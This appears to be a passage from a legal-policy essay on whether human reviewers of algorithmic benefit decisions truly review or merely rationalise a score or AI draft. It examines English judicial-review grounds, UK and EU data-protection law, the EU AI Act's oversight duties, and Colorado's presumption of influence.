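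Software may be able to catch some of these errors. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that explanations of benefit decisions can sound plausible while omitting the required legal authority or misstating the conditions for payment. It proposes checking explanations against a formal version of the rules, and demonstrates this on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. Such a check would stop a letter that relied on a nonexistent rule, but not one that gave a lawful ground unrelated to why the referee agreed.

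### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

Pasquale argues that in many cases a human must do the reasoning as well as sign it. Judges and ministers have always had clerks to draft for them, but Pasquale argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, while a language model only predicts text and cannot appreciate what a refusal would mean for the person who receives it.

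The argument about prediction is weak, because how a model produces a draft does not determine whether the draft's reasoning is sound. A referee can judge that by comparing the draft with the evidence. The argument about experience is stronger where the law requires compassion or a judgment about hardship, but it matters less when the decision depends only on whether someone's income was above a limit.

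Pasquale also argues that some laws give a decision to a particular person, who must then think about it, however capable the language model assisting them is. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a law required a minister to consider representations from the public before deciding whether to protect a site that First Nations women held sacred. The minister relied on a summary. Justice Burchett accepted that a minister may have help finding out what the documents contain, but held that he must evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

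A later Australian case involved more than 700 pages of submissions, and Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page. In his view, the official should read the main arguments and the points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he would have the legislature give the job to more people.

This rules out the five-minute referee more clearly than it does the rationalising one. A referee could read the machine's draft, be persuaded by it, and then study the main arguments with the answer already in mind. She would have applied her own mind to the case, but only after the draft had shaped how she saw it. She would have a better chance of evaluating the arguments herself if she read them before the draft.

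### The case for machine drafts

Officials without AI do not always read carefully either. A tired referee may miss a date on page 90 of a transcript or forget an exception that would help the claimant. An AI draft that mentions them could improve her decision and give her a true reason for it. Pasquale allows that AI might improve fairness by bringing together past rulings and the documents in the present case. He also cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has argued that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach good decisions without using too many resources.

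Delay matters too, especially to someone without wages. At three hours each, 1,000 rulings take 3,000 hours, compared with about 83 hours at the five minutes each planned in Nevada. If referees spent an hour on each case with the help of a draft, they could clear the backlog three times as fast as before and still have twelve times as long for each file as under the Nevada plan.

Whether the draft helped would depend on how they spent that hour. Suppose that 100 appeals each depend on one fact in the file. A hurried referee finds it in 70 of them, and a draft mentions it in 90. If she reads only the draft and checks its references, she will have the fact in 90 appeals, because checking references can expose made-up facts in the draft but not missing ones. If she also reads the file as carefully as before, and what she misses is unrelated to what the draft omits, she will find the fact in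 7 of the remaining 10, for a total of 97.

*Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews in the UK public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary's content was completely different from the original's. She noticed because she read it, but a colleague who relied on the summary might have arranged the wrong care, and would have had a clear, well-written reason for doing so.

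The best use of a model may therefore be the work that Justice Burchett allowed a minister's assistants to do. It could list the relevant facts with page references, identify the rules that apply and set out the strongest points for each side without recommending an outcome. The referee would then decide, note her grounds and have the model turn her notes into a letter. The model's omissions could still mislead her, but she would not be defending a conclusion it had suggested.

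Even this arrangement has a drawback if writing is what makes people think. The students who had to justify their choices may have accepted fewer flawed suggestions because they noticed, while writing, that they had no good reason to accept them. An official who gives a model a few words and lets it write the full explanation may never notice this. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same appeals with planted errors and having some write their own reasons while others edit a model's draft.

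## Can courts and regulators recognise a rationalised review?

Courts and regulators normally examine a review after it is over, using the file and the agency's account of how its officials work. They can often tell when nobody opened the documents, but it is much harder to show that an official who did open them had already made up her mind. The version of the rent claim in which the reviewer sincerely rationalised her refusal is a useful test of the legal rules.

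### Fettered discretion, relevance and fairness

In judicial review, an English court decides whether a public body acted lawfully and normally leaves the merits of the decision to that body. The judge works mostly from documents and written statements, and officials rarely face cross-examination. In 2023, Kazim and Tomlinson identified several established grounds on which a claimant could challenge over-reliance on an algorithm, but noted that the courts had not yet applied them to automation bias.

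A public body *fetters its discretion* if it follows a rule or another person's view so rigidly that it stops using the judgment the law gave it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An agency that refused every claim unless an algorithm cleared it would make the same mistake.

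The company in *Lavender* could prove its case because the housing minister had described the policy in his decision letter. An official who knowingly defers to a score might also reveal this in writing, but the rent reviewer would not, because she doesn't think she deferred to it.

A decision can also be unlawful if the official ignored something she had to consider or relied on something irrelevant. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that this might cover an official who looks at little besides the algorithm's output, though they warn that the ground is narrow. Using a score for a purpose it was not designed for might also count as relying on an irrelevant factor, or as a mistake of fact. For example, if the agency built its score to choose claims for closer checking, a score of 87 is not by itself a reason to refuse a claim.

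Some of these errors are easy to prove. If a refusal letter does not mention the tenancy agreement, the claimant can point this out, and the court does not have to ask whether automation bias was the cause. But the letter in the rent case discusses both documents and leaves out only the score, which the claimant has never heard of.

Procedural fairness may be more useful to the claimant. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had refused migrants permission to settle because the earnings they declared for immigration purposes did not match their tax returns. The Court of Appeal held that officials who suspected dishonesty had to tell applicants and let them respond before deciding. The rent reviewer also suspected something worse than a missing flat number. If the agency had to put its concerns to the claimant first, he could send a corrected bank statement. A reviewer who had been worried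 about the address would then probably pay him. If she found another ground for refusing, a judge could see from the file that her reason had changed.

A claimant who wins on one of these grounds may still not get the refusal quashed. An English court must normally withhold a remedy if the outcome would highly likely have been substantially the same without the error. A rationalising reviewer has already given the agency a separate reason for the refusal, so its lawyers can argue that any official would have refused the claim over the address. The claimant could answer with evidence, if he could get it, that the agency pays similar claims that were not flagged.

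Kazim and Tomlinson think the hardest claims are those that depend on data about many decisions. They imagine a system that sorts cases by risk, in which everyone marked high-risk receives an adverse decision. A claimant would need such data to show that officials had become too dependent on the marks, but the government often neither collects it in enough detail nor publishes it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can challenge a public body's failure to collect such data.

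### The duty to inquire

A challenge of that kind might rest on a duty that the House of Lords set out in the *Tameside* case. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Its teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary doubted that the council could select them in time and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to make the schools comprehensive.

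The House of Lords found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without their help.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argued that this duty applies when officials use AI, so a public body should inquire into the suitability and reliability of any system that materially influences a decision, as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily the body relies on the system.

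This approach has an advantage over the other grounds because a court would not need to know what the reviewer was thinking. It could instead check whether the agency has evidence of how many claims with a score of 87 turn out to be honest. If nobody ever checked this, the agency's test reports, or the lack of them, will show it, however convincing the refusal letters are.

The standard is low, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more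 officials rely on a system, the more important information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision.

Courts have sometimes expected more inquiry from officials. *Balajigari* also confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought. Campaigners believe the Home Office's IPIC tool may prompt detention decisions, among others.

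Rationalisation can defeat Huq's argument at an earlier stage. The inquiry into the system is required only if the system materially influenced the decision. The agency could reply that the reviewer relied on the address, so it didn't matter whether anyone knew how reliable the score was. A judge who took the letter at face value would have to agree.

A one-sided search might also breach the duty. If a phone call to the landlord would have settled where the man lived, his lawyer could argue that the reviewer knew too little to refuse. But under *Plantagenet Alliance* it isn't enough that a call would have been sensible, and a court might well find that two conflicting documents gave her enough information to decide.

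In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal did not require the claimant to show that the software had misled any particular officer. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their actions may affect equality. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before acting on it. The court said this was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes, and found that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

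Campaigners have started to examine other tools in a similar way. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the failure to assess adequately how two tools affect the quality of decisions and whether they discriminate. Challenging how tools are assessed seems a better approach than trying to discover what a caseworker was thinking. But an agency could test its software thoroughly and still have reviewers who search for grounds to agree with it.

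### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

UK data protection law depends more directly on what the human contributed, because its safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply if the human involvement was meaningful. Huq notes that this is true even when AI materially influenced the result.

Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through *profiling*, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This comes close to asking for the operative reason for the decision. On a strict reading, the rent refusal might fail the test, because the score led the reviewer to her conclusion and she used the documents only to word her explanation.

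A regulator working from a checklist would probably pass a rationalised review, because the reviewer had the authority, understanding and power to override that the ICO's draft guidance describes. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so they could settle whether such a review counts for some kinds of decision.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a more demanding standard. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it warns that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power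 to act on that view in the time available.

A reviewer who sincerely rationalises an algorithm's output fails the committee's standard, because the output shaped her view. This is hard to show, since she would tell an investigator that she had been independent and the file would support her account.

The ICO is better placed than a claimant to get evidence from outside the case file. Data protection law makes a public body responsible for showing that it complies, and the ICO can require the body to provide information. This could include computer logs, refusal rates with and without a flag, and the instructions given to staff. It is uncertain whether the ICO will ask for this information, as it seems to have published no finding on the complaint about IPIC.

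### Scores that others follow in the EU

Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the main question is still whether a decision was based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

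The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it as a decision. The national court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

This shifts attention from the last person to handle the file to the effect of the score, which a rationalised letter conceals. The ruling could therefore help someone in the claimant's position in an EU country. UK courts may take it into account but need not follow it.

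The rate at which officials follow a score is an imperfect guide, though. In an earlier example, 100 of 300 flagged claims were unfounded, but reviewers who searched for serious discrepancies found them in 220. They would refuse 73 per cent, well short of "almost all", although the flag had prompted every search. If 98 of 100 flagged claims were unfounded, careful reviewers who never saw the flag would refuse about 98 per cent. A court that looked only at the rate could therefore miss the rationalisation in the first case and condemn honest review in the second. It would need to know how reviewers treat similar claims without a flag.

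Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public body, in a case about the employment-service algorithm whose results the agency had called a "second opinion". A lower court had accepted that advisers made the decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the advisers' formal right to make the final decision did not settle how far the algorithm guided them in practice. That is the right question to ask about rationalisation, and answering it requires evidence of how the advisers worked as well as the agency's instructions to them.

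Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's checks on drivers suspected of fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that trained staff investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before Uber removed a driver. In 2023 the Court of Appeal found the human contribution merely symbolic, because Uber had not shown enough about what its staff did or knew. The courts disagreed largely because the appeal court expected Uber to prove more. A firm that kept long case notes might have satisfied the appeal court, whether or not the notes gave the true reasons for its decisions.

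### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Before any particular decision is made, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

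Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. The article does not mention the tendency to invent reasons for that reliance afterwards. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

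These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most systems of this kind. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030.

The rent reviewer could satisfy everything Article 14 requires of a human overseer. She may have completed a course on automation bias that morning and still become suspicious when she saw the score. Awareness of the bias is also easier to document than to test. An agency can show a regulator that all its staff took the course, but the regulator cannot tell from the certificates whether anyone later spotted a wrong recommendation.

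Article 86 may help the claimant more. It gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. He would at least learn that a score existed. But if the agency relied on the reviewer's own account of the score's role, she might sincerely say that it had only prompted her to look more closely.

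### Colorado's presumption

Colorado, by contrast, presumes that a score influenced a decision if someone looked at it while making that decision, under rules that its attorney general adopted in November 2026. The organisation has to produce evidence to rebut that presumption.

The rules implement the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the statute, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The attorney general may set presumptions to clarify when an output meets this test.

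*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted rules, which presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In one of the rules' examples, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced the manager's choice because the manager saw it.

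The manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. Relevant evidence includes proof that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so properly. The organisation can also point to a decision that went against the output. A manager who simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not rebut the presumption.

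If the presumption stands and the decision goes against someone, that person must receive, within 30 days, a plain-language account of what the system contributed. The person can also ask how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The statute does not require anyone to correct the score itself. The rent claimant would still benefit from learning about the score and where its data came from, because he might then find the wrong entry in another department's records.

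The human reconsidering the case must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". According to Staney, the adopted rules also prohibit AI assistance in this second review. That would stop an organisation from having a chatbot check a score, but a reviewer who knows the first decision was a refusal could still look for reasons to defend it.

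The presumption determines who loses when nobody can establish what happened. In the earlier example, 50 reviewers refused a claim and the flag accounted for about 40 of the refusals. If each claimant had to prove that the flag decided his case, all 50 might fail, since nobody could say which refusals it had caused. If the agency had to prove that the flag did not matter, and could not, all 50 would get the disclosure and the chance of a fresh review. About ten would have been refused anyway, but including them would add only some paperwork and a second look.

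Colorado's rebuttal evidence could remove much of the presumption's protection. Suppose that 30 of the 50 files contain good records of the reviewer's time, reading and authority, and that they are equally common whether or not the flag caused the refusal. If these records rebut the presumption, about 24 of the 40 affected claimants lose its protection. The rent reviewer's twenty minutes with the documents would count in the agency's favour, even though she spent them looking for a reason to refuse.

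Evidence that an official decided against the output is no more reliable. It would not be available for the rent refusal, which agreed with the flag. If an agency could cite overrides in other cases, Ben's mostly mistaken overrides would count as much as Asha's mostly correct ones.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, shows how a disclosure might fall short. The draft would have required an accurate account of the main reasons for a decision, including the person's score if it was one of them. But one of its sample letters says that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", which would fit all four histories of the rent claim.

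### Whether Colorado covers public bodies

It is unclear whether the Colorado law would apply to a government benefits office. The statute covers decisions on "essential government services and public benefits", along with decisions on eligibility and renewal. But its duties fall on a "deployer", defined as "a person doing business in Colorado". The text neither names state agencies as deployers nor exempts them. A company that assessed claims for the state would fit the definition more easily than the agency itself.

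The law excludes some activities related to fraud prevention, so an agency might argue that it does not cover a tool that flags suspicious claims. It also excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. A language model that recommended refusing an unemployment claim would not be excluded on that ground, but one that only summarised the hearing might be, even if the summary left out the fact that would have won the appeal.

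Nobody has yet seen how the presumption works in practice. Staney reported in early December 2026 that the rules were not yet final and that a court order had paused enforcement while xAI, an AI company, challenged the law. Claimants could not sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after organisations have had 60 days to correct a violation.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human is involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A rationalising reviewer could meet all three conditions and so take the system outside the rules. In Colorado, the same reviewer would at least have to provide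 evidence. California's rules do not cover public benefits, and they apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal information.

### What kind of evidence would expose it

The laws use overlapping kinds of evidence, and most of them are better at exposing rubber-stamping than rationalisation.

| Evidence | Where it is most useful | Rubber-stamping | Sincere rationalisation |
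|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on file | English judicial review | Sometimes visible in standard wording | Usually hidden by specific reasons |
| Time spent | Colorado's rebuttal evidence | Often visible | Usually hidden, since a search takes time |
| Authority to override | UK guidance, EU AI Act, California, Colorado | Visible only if authority is missing | Hidden if the reviewer has authority |
| Patterns across decisions | *SCHUFA*, judicial review if the data exist | Often visible | Visible for a group, with suitable comparisons |

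Patterns across decisions are the most promising evidence of rationalised review, although they cannot prove what happened in one case. They are most useful when read alongside the refusal letters, because reviewers who rationalise will leave the score out of their reasons, even though a reviewer who knowingly relies on it can say so.

A law could require an agency to explain such a pattern without the claimant first having to prove what any official was thinking. For example, it could presume that a flag influenced every refusal of a flagged claim, and let the agency rebut this only with comparisons between flagged and unflagged claims or with results from test cases. An agency would find this rule harder to satisfy with a well-written file than Colorado's list. The rule would also be expensive for a small council with few similar cases. Such a council might have to disclose the score routinely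 instead, which might be better for the claimant anyway.

The Law Commission of England and Wales added public-sector automated decision-making to its programme in 2025, and New Zealand's Law Commission also has a project on it. Either could recommend who should have to prove that a human review was real and which records an agency must keep. Provisional decisions saved before reviewers see the algorithm's score would be especially useful, because a claimant's lawyer could compare them with the final decisions.
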